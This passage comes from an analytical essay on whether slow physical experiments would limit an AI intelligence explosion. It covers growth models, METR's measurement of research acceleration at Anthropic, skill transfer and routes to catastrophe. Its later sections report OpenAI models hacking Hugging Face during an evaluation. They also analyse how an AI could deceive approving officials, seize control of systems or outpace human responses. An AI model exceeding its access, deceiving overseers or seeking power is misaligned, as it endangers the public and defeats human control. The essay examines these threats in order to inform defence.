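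An explosion in the ordinary sense can happen without an asymptote. Suppose each generation takes three months and adds the square of the current capability. Capability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, and reaches about 3.3 million after the fifth generation, fifteen months from the start. Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion requires years of progress in months, and a fixed three-month delay doesn't prevent that if the gains per generation are large enough.

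Ord considers a gentler course more plausible, in which each generation multiplies capability by a roughly constant factor. At first people do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth continues exponentially at a much higher rate. Eventually the AI approaches some limit of its hardware, its algorithms or intelligence itself, and capability levels off.

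For example, if each generation doubles capability and the generation time falls from a year to a month, growth rises from twofold to about four-thousandfold a year, then stays at that rate. Ord warns that even a steady tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

Thorstad argues that nobody has adequately supported the growth assumptions behind the intelligence explosion, which he defines as a long period of accelerating growth that leaves machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Many quantities grow explosively for a while and then stop. For example, world population grew so quickly in the early and middle twentieth century that a 1960 model predicted it would be infinite by 2026, but it is actually a little over 8 billion.

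He gives five reasons for scepticism, including that such an extraordinary claim needs unusually strong evidence and that ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. He also argues that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process, and that physical limits such as energy, heat and the size of atoms will eventually stop hardware from improving.

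The fifth reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research that found exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration.

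Ord points out that whether gains are linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 points a player gains multiplies their odds against the same opponent by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly by rating but exponentially by odds. Neither scale is obviously the right measure of intelligence, so the chess results can't show that intelligence grows slowly.

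The falling productivity of research is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive either. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold, yet chips kept improving at the same exponential rate because companies spent far more on research, drawing ever more people and money from outside. In a software loop, better AI would itself supply the extra labour, and *r* measures whether it would supply enough.

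Thorstad's objection to Chalmers also applies to estimates of *r*. Chalmers argued that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably produce a larger increase in the next machine. His evidence was that Alan Turing invented the computer and an average person invents nothing important, though the difference in their ability is fairly small. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful, so it can't show that gains will stay large over many rounds. Estimates of *r* use much more data, but they too cover only a limited stretch of the past. Ord agrees that measurements over a finite period can neither confirm nor rule out growth to an asymptote unless one assumes a particular formula.

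These objections work best against the idea that growth will continue until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than people. They are weaker against a tenfold speed-up lasting a year or two. Thorstad accepts that research can have constant or even increasing returns for a time, and a year or two might be enough to put an AI far ahead.

### Byrnes's small research project

In *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) takes almost the opposite view. He argues that today's language models will never become superintelligent, but that a more brain-like kind of AI could do so after very little research. He guesses that once such an AI can do anything impressive enough to look relevant, it would need 0 to 30 person-years of further work to become superintelligent. He says the scenario *AI 2027* puts the corresponding figure for language models in the millions.

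Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. People have invented farming, science and rockets using one basic brain design, which is simple enough for our genes to specify and didn't have to be redesigned for each task. He concludes that there must be a fairly simple learning method that AI researchers haven't found. He guesses that training it to human level would take something like one gaming graphics card and perhaps a couple of weeks. He thinks AI using this method would go from looking relevant to superintelligence in two years at most, and might do so within a single training run.

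Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself. Language models get much of their ability by imitating human writing, so they reach a useful level quickly and then, in his view, struggle to go beyond it. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. Most of the effort would go into reaching human level, and passing it would take little more.

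If he is right, the shortage of compute in Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model largely disappears. A company with a hundred thousand chips could run a hundred thousand full-sized experiments at once, and even a small group could run several. Each experiment might still take weeks, but few would be left to run.

The brain shows that better learning methods than today's are possible, but it doesn't show that the last stage of finding one is short. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to test nervous systems, and genes carry only the designs that survived. Byrnes presents his numbers as guesses, and he expects the new method to take much longer to discover than to improve.

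To explain why nobody has found the new method yet, he compares it to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that had remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. The hypothesis has since been proved, in November 2026, with the help of AI. The proof doesn't refute his comparison, but it makes it harder to accept his prediction that language models will remain ordinary research tools, like search engines, and play only a supporting part in finding the method.

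### What METR found at Anthropic

Measurements from inside an AI company can show whether research is speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed public attempt. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

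METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is a single score that combines many benchmark results. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

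METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

Compute for experiments is a different matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips to test their ideas. Counting that extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to

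(research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

Doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. With a fixed amount of compute, a tenfold pace would take about 66 times as much labour. That is a large increase, but well within reach of a company that could run millions of AI researchers. In this model, a shortage of experiments slows the loop but doesn't stop it. If σ were zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model, no amount of extra labour would be enough to reach the tenfold pace.

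METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI without human help, less than a year away. But experiments fast enough for a doubled pace of research might be too slow for a tenfold one. A three-month training run delays a company much more if its researchers have the next design ready after a week.

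Outsiders can't check much of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question.

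Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August the company told the public AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Its private report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

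In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1% early in the year. People still supervised the work at a high level, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

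By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, AI would also have to speed up the work that people lead, or research would need some other help, such as extra compute for experiments. The code figure can overstate the speedup, because writing code faster doesn't shorten a training run.

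The measured acceleration is still good evidence that slow experiments haven't stopped AI research from speeding up. But as Lorica notes, much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the gains extend to messier work.

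## Does skill gained where feedback is fast carry over to where it is slow?

If the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic continues and AI research explodes, the result might be an AI that thinks better about everything, including biology and war, or one that is extraordinarily good only at tasks whose results a computer can check. The middle version of the fast-thinker argument depends on the first kind, because an AI can manage with fewer slow experiments only if it has good judgement about them.

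The usual models of the loop don't show which kind would emerge. Ord points out that they often model growth in the efficiency of AI, meaning how much research labour a given set of chips can supply. He therefore calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. A company could end up with a billion AI researchers who are no wiser than the first million. Ord adds that those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, so these models may understate what would happen.

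### Reed's Goodhart singularity

Reed (2026) makes the fullest case that the skill would stay narrow, in *The Goodhart Singularity*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to score higher and higher on its tests without getting much better at most things outside.

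Reed thinks AI systems become good at whatever they get to practise, with little general ability behind the separate skills. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI. Each exercise takes one engineer about a week and fixes a single failure noticed in a leading model. If skills carried over freely, AI companies would not need to fix failures one at a time.

Reed argues that the data needed to practise most kinds of work don't exist. Programming is an exception, because the internet is full of actual code. For running a company or designing a military drone, the internet mostly has descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He guesses that without the internet, getting AI to program as well as it does today would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most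 other kinds of work are in that position now. An AI that learns more from each example would still need examples to learn from.

Reed doubts that simulation can make up for slow feedback, because an AI can't tell whether simulated practice is working unless it can compare the results with real ones. He notes that even in programming, the people who maintain the software would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real programs.

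Reed also makes a version of Hayek's argument. Nobody can look up what customers will pay for a new product, because customers find out only when someone offers it to them. He compares this to Twilight Imperium, a complicated board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the plan is usually useless about five minutes in.

Reed's argument is strongest against an AI that improves in isolation and then emerges able to do everything. It is weaker against companies that improve their models while millions of people use them, as Cursor did with its code editor. Reed expects AI to become superhuman eventually, through this kind of slow, expensive contact with customers. He also thinks AI companies might take over whole industries one by one to get the data.

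### The case that skill carries over

The human brain is Byrnes's main evidence for a simple general learning method, but it is better evidence for fast learning than for skill without experience. It is the obvious counterexample to the claim that every skill needs its own practice, because people learned to build rockets although their ancestors never practised rocketry. But the rocket engineers themselves did practise, on many rockets that exploded.

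Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested transfer in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They examined more than 20 models that developers had trained further to reason. Most of those that did well at mathematics had not improved much in other areas. They then trained one model on mathematics alone in two ways. Its gains carried over to other subjects when it learned by trial and error, but it often got worse at those subjects when it learned by imitating worked solutions. This is good evidence that some reasoning skill transfers and that the training method matters. However, the other subjects were also standard tests with quick answers, so the study doesn't show whether the skill would carry over to work with slow feedback, such as planning a drug trial.

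Yudkowsky expects a lot of transfer, but only to skills that can be clearly tested. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the methods behind that proof should generalise to "anything you can definitely test", including building better AI. A drug trial is a definite test, but it takes years. Yudkowsky and Reed therefore disagree less about which skills an AI can acquire than about how many slow tests it would need to acquire them.

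A better learner might need very few. The time it takes to learn from experience is roughly

examples needed × time per example / number of examples under way at once

Suppose a skill takes 10,000 examples to learn, each example takes a year, and 100 can run at the same time. Learning the skill takes a century. A learner that needs only ten examples can run them all at once and finish in a year. People would find that astonishingly fast, though the learner can't finish any sooner and can't start until someone lets it try the work. In some fields each example takes much longer. The designers of a drug such as rentosertib wait about ten years for one final verdict.

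Reed replies that AI researchers in a data centre could not develop such a learner, because they would have no varied set of real problems on which to compare learning methods. This seems too strong, since researchers can set aside whole families of digital problems, train a system on the rest, and measure how quickly it learns the ones it has never seen. Such a test would still not show whether a system that quickly learns an unfamiliar program or game would also quickly learn an unfamiliar factory.

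In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI may get past a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by learning from its own actions in simulations and in the real world. Learning in the real world would take as long as Reed fears. For Chan and colleagues, "the key question" is how far the methods that worked in mathematics and programming will generalise. They allow that AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it does in general, which would give society more time to respond.

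### Where a computer can check the answer

Mathematics is the clearest case of fast feedback, and AI has made extraordinary progress in it. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but had improved a known result on a related problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

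*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is written in Lean and is 17 million lines long, probably more than people had ever written in that language. A computer can check every step of a Lean proof, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers ran this check in about a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

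Nobody had to understand the argument to be sure that it was right. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge also guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to a promising one, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

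Claude needed no such guidance to find an important result in computer science. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether any assignment of true or false to *n* variables meets a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999, was that for some constant *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps. OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it in October 2026, with methods whose exponents grow more slowly than *n*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) states that a research version of Claude found the core method with no human input, using 14 million tokens of output. At Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens for a day of expert work, that is about 28 working days.

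OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is correct but has no practical use so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the method tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the method also gives nothing new for related problems such as finding the shortest route through many cities. A proof checker rewards a model for being right, whether or not the result is useful.

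Failed attempts also matter less when checking is fast. In early October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in a day than in the previous three decades. Yet the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. In mathematics, an AI can simply discard its failures. Drugs that enter human trials have a similar success rate, with about one in ten eventually winning approval, but each failure can take years and harm patients.

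Fortnow admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that in 2022 he did not imagine AI would be finding proofs itself within five years. He still doubts that AI will soon settle whether P equals NP, because he thinks a proof needs techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. He repeated that view in December in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Since AI exceeded his earlier expectations so quickly, his doubt is weak evidence of a lasting limit.

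Some of these results are about the equations of physics. Scientific American reported in September that an OpenAI model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes predict infinite speeds. Real fluids can't move infinitely fast, so the equations must fail in those cases. The proof required no experiments, but finding out what a real fluid does in those cases will require studying one.

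*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) tests calculations in theoretical physics with 50 unpublished research problems, each of which would typically take a world expert a day or less. It scores only the final answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem, and found mistakes in some of the human solutions. Chandra and colleagues also discuss why AI agents have not yet led any breakthrough in theoretical physics, despite this ability. One plausible reason is that people had already chosen the benchmark's questions and made sure they had definite answers, which is often the hard part of research.

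### Where people or events decide

Alpöge expects the progress to spread. He described what he saw while working on the proof as "one dawn across science" (quoted in Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*). AI's record on vaguer and slower tasks is more mixed.

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) gives AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, such as animations, product designs and architectural drawings. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. No program can make that judgement reliably, because a client might reject a drawing for reasons that nobody wrote down.

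The best agent managed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had managed 41.3%, about sixteen times as many. GPT-6 Astra, which had answered 98% of the physics problems correctly, managed about 21%. Astra's two scores aren't directly comparable, since the projects may be harder than the calculations. But they show that a model can get almost all of a set of expert calculations right and still fail most ordinary commissions.

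Forecasting has clear answers that arrive late. The forecasting site Metaculus asks professional forecasters and AI systems about public events, then waits to see what happens. To compare the two groups, it takes the probability that each gave to the actual outcome and calculates

score = 100 × ln(professionals' probability / bots' probability)

In spring 2025, professional forecasters led the bots by an average of roughly 20 points per question, about the lead they would get by giving the correct outcome a 61% probability when the bots gave it 50%. On questions from May to August 2026, a team of ten professionals led a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, December 2026). That lead is equivalent to giving the correct outcome 50.13% instead of 50%.

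Judging which research is worth doing has been much harder for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tests whether models can pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' verdict 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. Random guessing would do that well about once in 25 attempts, so even the best result is only modest evidence of skill. When Sarah Wang ran the test on three newer models in November, two scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

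*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who are often wrong about which research will succeed, so a model with better judgement could lose points for disagreeing with them. This probably doesn't explain the low scores, though, because a model with excellent judgement would presumably still agree with the experts on the easier pairs.

### Fast feedback or long records?

The tests fit Reed's account fairly well at first sight, since AI does best where a computer can check the answer. But these tasks differ in more than the speed of feedback:

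| Task | Who or what decides | Wait for a verdict on new work | Past examples with known outcomes | AI compared with experts in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | A proof checker | Up to about a day | Many, and AI can make more | Has solved famous problems that experts had not |
| Forecasting public events | The event | Weeks or months | Many | About equal |
| Freelance projects | Human judges | Until a person has looked at it | Many finished products, few records of the work | At least as good on 41% of projects |
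| Choosing research proposals | Experts' opinions | Months or years to see if the research works | Few | Probably worse |

Forecasting is an exception, because AI has caught up with the professionals, which would be surprising if slow feedback were the main obstacle. This is probably because forecasting has a long record of questions whose answers are now known. Developers can ask a model about an event that happened after its training data ended and score the forecast immediately. Hurricane models learned from past weather in the same way.

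This suggests a change to Reed's argument. An AI can learn quickly about a slow process if people have kept good records of what was tried and what happened. It has much more trouble where people disagree about what counts as success, or where nobody kept such records. For example, nobody knows how a company's discarded strategies would have turned out.

Even this conclusion is tentative. Mathematics and programming both have fast feedback, plentiful data and clear rewards, so we can't tell from AI's success in them which of these matters most. AI companies have also put far more effort into programming than into fields such as architecture, so a low score may sometimes mean only that nobody has tried very hard yet.

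The rise in the *Remote Labor Index* counts against any claim that vague tasks are out of reach. It may mean that general skill is carrying over, or that companies have collected many similar projects for their models to practise on, which is the piecemeal progress Reed describes. We can't tell which from the scores alone. The difference may not matter much to whether AI will outpace people at office work, but it does matter in fields where similar projects can't be collected in a year.

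### Predicting experiments before anyone runs them

If a model could reliably predict the results of experiments, many experiments would become unnecessary. This kind of transfer would support the fast-thinker argument most, because the model could use its skill at reading and reasoning to avoid slow tests.

Language models did surprisingly well in early tests of predicting experimental results. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, collected 200 summaries of recent experiments and paired each with a version with an altered result. Language models picked the real one 81% of the time on average, compared with 63% for neuroscientists. Both had a much easier task than predicting a result from scratch, because the real result was always one of the two options.

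In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the effects in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects. The correlation was just as high for experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model wasn't just remembering the answers. It did much worse on a set of larger studies that compared many treatments.

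Some of this skill has to be learned from past results, because general reasoning is not enough by itself. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models two ideas for improving an AI system and asked which had worked better. OpenAI's o3, one of the best reasoning models of its time, did no better than guessing. An older model that the researchers had trained on thousands of past comparisons and allowed to search the literature got 77% right. On a smaller set of ideas about language processing, their system scored 64%, compared with 49% for human experts.

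Chan and colleagues also report that AI in some situations predicts better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. This ability is still uneven, since newer models scored low on *TASTE* and on *LabBench*, where they rarely chose the right next experiment.

Even an imperfect predictor can save a lot of tests. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas, of which 10 would work, and a model judges each idea correctly 80% of the time. The model picks out 8 of the 10 good ideas, along with 18 of the 90 bad ones. The laboratory can then find 8 good ideas with 26 tests, about a third of the roughly 80 it would need if it tested ideas at random. With a 95% accurate model, it would need about a seventh as many tests per good idea as with random testing. In either case, the laboratory would miss the good ideas that the model rejected.

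Accuracy probably also depends on how much the new experiment resembles old ones. A model can predict the result of a familiar kind of survey because researchers have run thousands like it. The experiments that most change a field often contradict the existing evidence. A model trained on the medical literature of the 1990s, for example, would probably have been wrong about the large American trial of hormones after menopause.

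## Does a fast thinker need new knowledge of the world to be dangerous?

When an AI can't predict how an experiment will turn out, it has to wait for the result. Kelly, on his blog The Technium, and Lysford, in Desystemize, used this point to reassure worried readers.

This advice makes sense only if an AI needs new discoveries before it can do great harm. Kelly's main examples are benefits, such as longer lives and working fusion, which depend on knowledge nobody has yet. But many kinds of harm require no new discoveries, since people have known for thousands of years how to start wars, steal and overthrow governments.

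Lysford partly withdraws this reassurance at the end of the essay, telling readers to worry after all because people are giving control to algorithms much stupider than themselves. A machine with enough control could do a lot of damage without discovering anything.

### Luuk's chain of conditions

Luuk, whose simulation compared slow and fast tests, also worked out what a rapid catastrophe would require. By "fast" he means anything from minutes to a couple of weeks, and by "slow" he means months to years. His chain has six links:

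1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It either knows enough to cause a catastrophe already or lacks some of the knowledge.
3. If it lacks some, it gets the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns its knowledge into control over something that can do catastrophic harm.
5. The knowledge and control together make it able to cause the catastrophe.
6. It quickly uses that ability.

The objection from experiment applies only to the third link. Suppose there is a probability *q* that existing knowledge is enough, and a probability *f* that the system could get any missing knowledge quickly. The chance that it has the knowledge in time is then

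*q* + (1 − *q*)*f*

If *q* is 40% and *f* is 50%, the chance is 70%. If slow experiments make quick discovery impossible, *f* is zero and the chance falls to 40%. These numbers are invented, but whatever the true ones are, the objection can't bring the chance below *q*.

Luuk derives three routes to rapid catastrophe from the chain:

| Route | What the AI still needs | Do slow experiments delay it? |
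|---|---|---|
| Existing knowledge is enough | Control of something dangerous that already exists | No |
| The decisive steps are digital | Control, and perhaps knowledge it can get by running tests on computers | Very little |
| The AI must invent new physical technology | Control, and knowledge that only physical tests can supply | Yes, usually by months or years |

Kelly attacked a scenario in which an AI designs molecular machines and has them two days later. That scenario depends on new physical technology, and Kelly's objection works well against it. Luuk agrees with the objection, but it doesn't apply to the other two routes.

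Luuk says that these conditions are enough for a rapid catastrophe, but that one could also happen in other ways, such as an experiment going wrong by accident. The chain doesn't cover slower catastrophes. He considers only how quickly an AI could do harm, not whether it would want to.

### When existing knowledge is enough

A team at RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, asked how an AI might wipe out humanity through nuclear war, disease or climate change. Michael Vermeer describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team judged extinction very hard to cause but couldn't rule it out. An AI would have to aim for extinction, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to carry on without people afterwards.

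None of these requirements is a scientific discovery, although some of the scenarios would take new technical work. Extinction is also a very demanding standard, since a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. An AI trying only to seize power would have to do much less.

Luuk points out that rulers of ordinary ability have done enormous harm after inheriting an autocratic state, while understanding little about economics or public health. He describes an agent's real-world impact as the sum of three parts:

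impact = *IKC* + *KC* + *C*

Here *I* is intelligence, *K* is knowledge and *C* is control, each on a scale from 0 to 1. For an agent with a *K* of 0.5 and a *C* of 0.1, raising intelligence from 0.1 to 1 increases impact by less than a third, from 0.155 to 0.2, while doubling control doubles impact.

This result follows from the formula, which Luuk calls an accounting device, not a measured law. The formula also treats intelligence and control as separate, but clever people often use their intelligence to gain control, and a clever machine might too. Luuk addresses this possibility in the fourth link of his chain.

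Existing knowledge may also be less useful than it looks. Luuk notes that essential details can be missing, unreliable or tacit. In the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, only about 5% of novices with AI completed the main series of laboratory tasks, although much has been written about such work. This route is therefore most plausible where the dangerous thing already exists and works, and the AI lacks only permission to use it.

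### What speed alone can do

Digital attacks suit a fast thinker best, because an attempt can succeed or fail within seconds. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI technology, during an evaluation (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a country of 50 million geniuses appears, each taking ten cognitive actions for every one a person takes. He thinks such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world, militarily or through influence, if it chose to. He doesn't think it would necessarily choose to, and he expects people to overcome the danger if they act carefully.

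If a government takes two weeks to agree on a response, each of these geniuses has the equivalent of 20 weeks to prepare for it, and together they can do about 19 million person-years of thinking. At 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, each would have almost four years.

Lee subtitled his essay in Understanding AI "The world isn't a giant chess game," meaning that real problems involve hidden information and surprises. That is true, and it makes planning harder. But chess also protects the slower player because the two sides take turns, so someone who thinks ten times faster still gets only one move at a time. In a conflict over computer networks or financial markets, neither side has to wait for the other to move.

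Speed may help even when plans go wrong. Lee quotes the military saying that no plan survives contact with the enemy. When both sides' plans fail, the side that can replan in a minute has an advantage over one that needs a day. The advantage is smaller if the new plan requires moving ships or troops, which travel no faster than before.

Amodei answers the objection that an AI has no body by saying that it could take over existing robots and self-driving cars, or have new robots built. He also doubts that it would need them, since people often act on behalf of someone they have never met.

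Lee expects people to refuse to help unless they understand what they are doing and why. The American atomic bomb project is some evidence against this, since most of the more than 100,000 people who worked on it during the Second World War didn't know what they were making. But they knew they were working for their own government in wartime. An AI would need a similarly convincing employer, either a real one it influenced or one it made up.

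A person who controls an AI might be able to use it in the same way, and this would not depend on new physics or biology. Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. They worry about secret access to the best systems, and about AI that is very good at persuading important decision-makers. Seizing a state has always required many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. If AI did their jobs, a would-be dictator would need far fewer people to cooperate.

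### What could stop a fast thinker

Clever planning doesn't help a system that can't get permission to act. Luuk recommends requiring several people to approve a critical action separately, and using physical keys that no program can turn. He calls this putting "physics in the loop". The aim is to give digital systems the delays that Kelly saw in cells and colliders.

Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of deceiving any one official. If three officials must approve an action independently, the chance of deceiving all of them is one in a thousand. But an AI that could try this at a thousand separate organisations would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, some officials would report the attempts, which would put the others on guard. But if all three officials rely on the same forged document, their decisions aren't independent, and the chance of deceiving all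 of them is higher than one in a thousand.

Luuk argues that intelligence alone doesn't ensure that a superintelligence could exploit a complex system. It would also have to get the information and access it needed to use a flaw, and act before anyone responded. Whether it could do so depends on how people have built the particular system. Critics think that every complex system has a flaw and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk concedes that if they are right, restricting AI's control is futile in the end, and safety depends on making AI without harmful goals.

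Luuk's safeguards also have to be in place before the AI acts. They can't stop a purely digital action that is over before anyone reacts, such as a rapid series of bank transfers with no separate approval. Companies have a commercial reason to remove approvals, which make their AI slower and less useful. This is relevant to Lysford's worry that people will hand over control without any machine having to take it.

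Defenders will have AI too, and Chan and colleagues expect that in cybersecurity, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other. They add that human procedures could still slow the defenders. For example, a hospital may want to test a software fix before installing it on machines that keep patients alive.

Lee goes further and expects no single system to dominate, because useful knowledge is so scattered. This is a good reason to doubt that one AI could beat everyone at everything. It is less reassuring about attacks that need to succeed only once, because an attacker can do damage without being stronger than the defenders.

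The balance that Lee expects also depends on rivals staying close. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models were about four months behind the best private ones. If progress became ten times faster and the delay stayed at four months, followers would be behind by what is now 40 months of progress. The delay might shrink if followers also used AI to speed up their research, but nobody knows whether it would.

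### When slow physical work hurts the defence

Slow physical work can hold back defence more than attack, as Chan and colleagues' comparison of viruses and vaccines suggests. After Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine, it took about 15 months for the world to administer the first billion doses of Covid-19 vaccines from all makers. Faster thinking could have done little to shorten most of that delay.

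An example shows what happens when thinking gets faster on both sides. Suppose a new threat takes two years of thinking and one month of physical work, while protection against it takes two years of thinking and a year of manufacturing and distribution. If both sides start together, the threat is ready after 25 months and the protection after 36, so people are unprotected for 11 months.

If thinking becomes instant, the threat is ready after one month and the protection after 12. People are still unprotected for 11 months, but a new threat could now appear every month, so a dozen could arrive by the time the first protection is ready. Equally fast thinking doesn't keep the two sides equal when one has much more physical work to do.

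Protection that works against many threats would help most here, especially if people built it in advance. For infectious disease, this includes clean indoor air and stores of good masks. Chan and colleagues likewise recommend starting on defences now, because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. They also warn that the order of inventions matters, because an AI that can help with dangerous biology might arrive before anyone has good ways to prevent its misuse.

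The need for physical work can favour defenders too. Governments and companies can work openly in thousands of laboratories and factories, while an attacker who has to stay hidden can use only a few. If both sides need to build a lot, the side with more factories has the advantage. Slow physical work hurts whichever side must do most of it.

### How much warning slow experiments give

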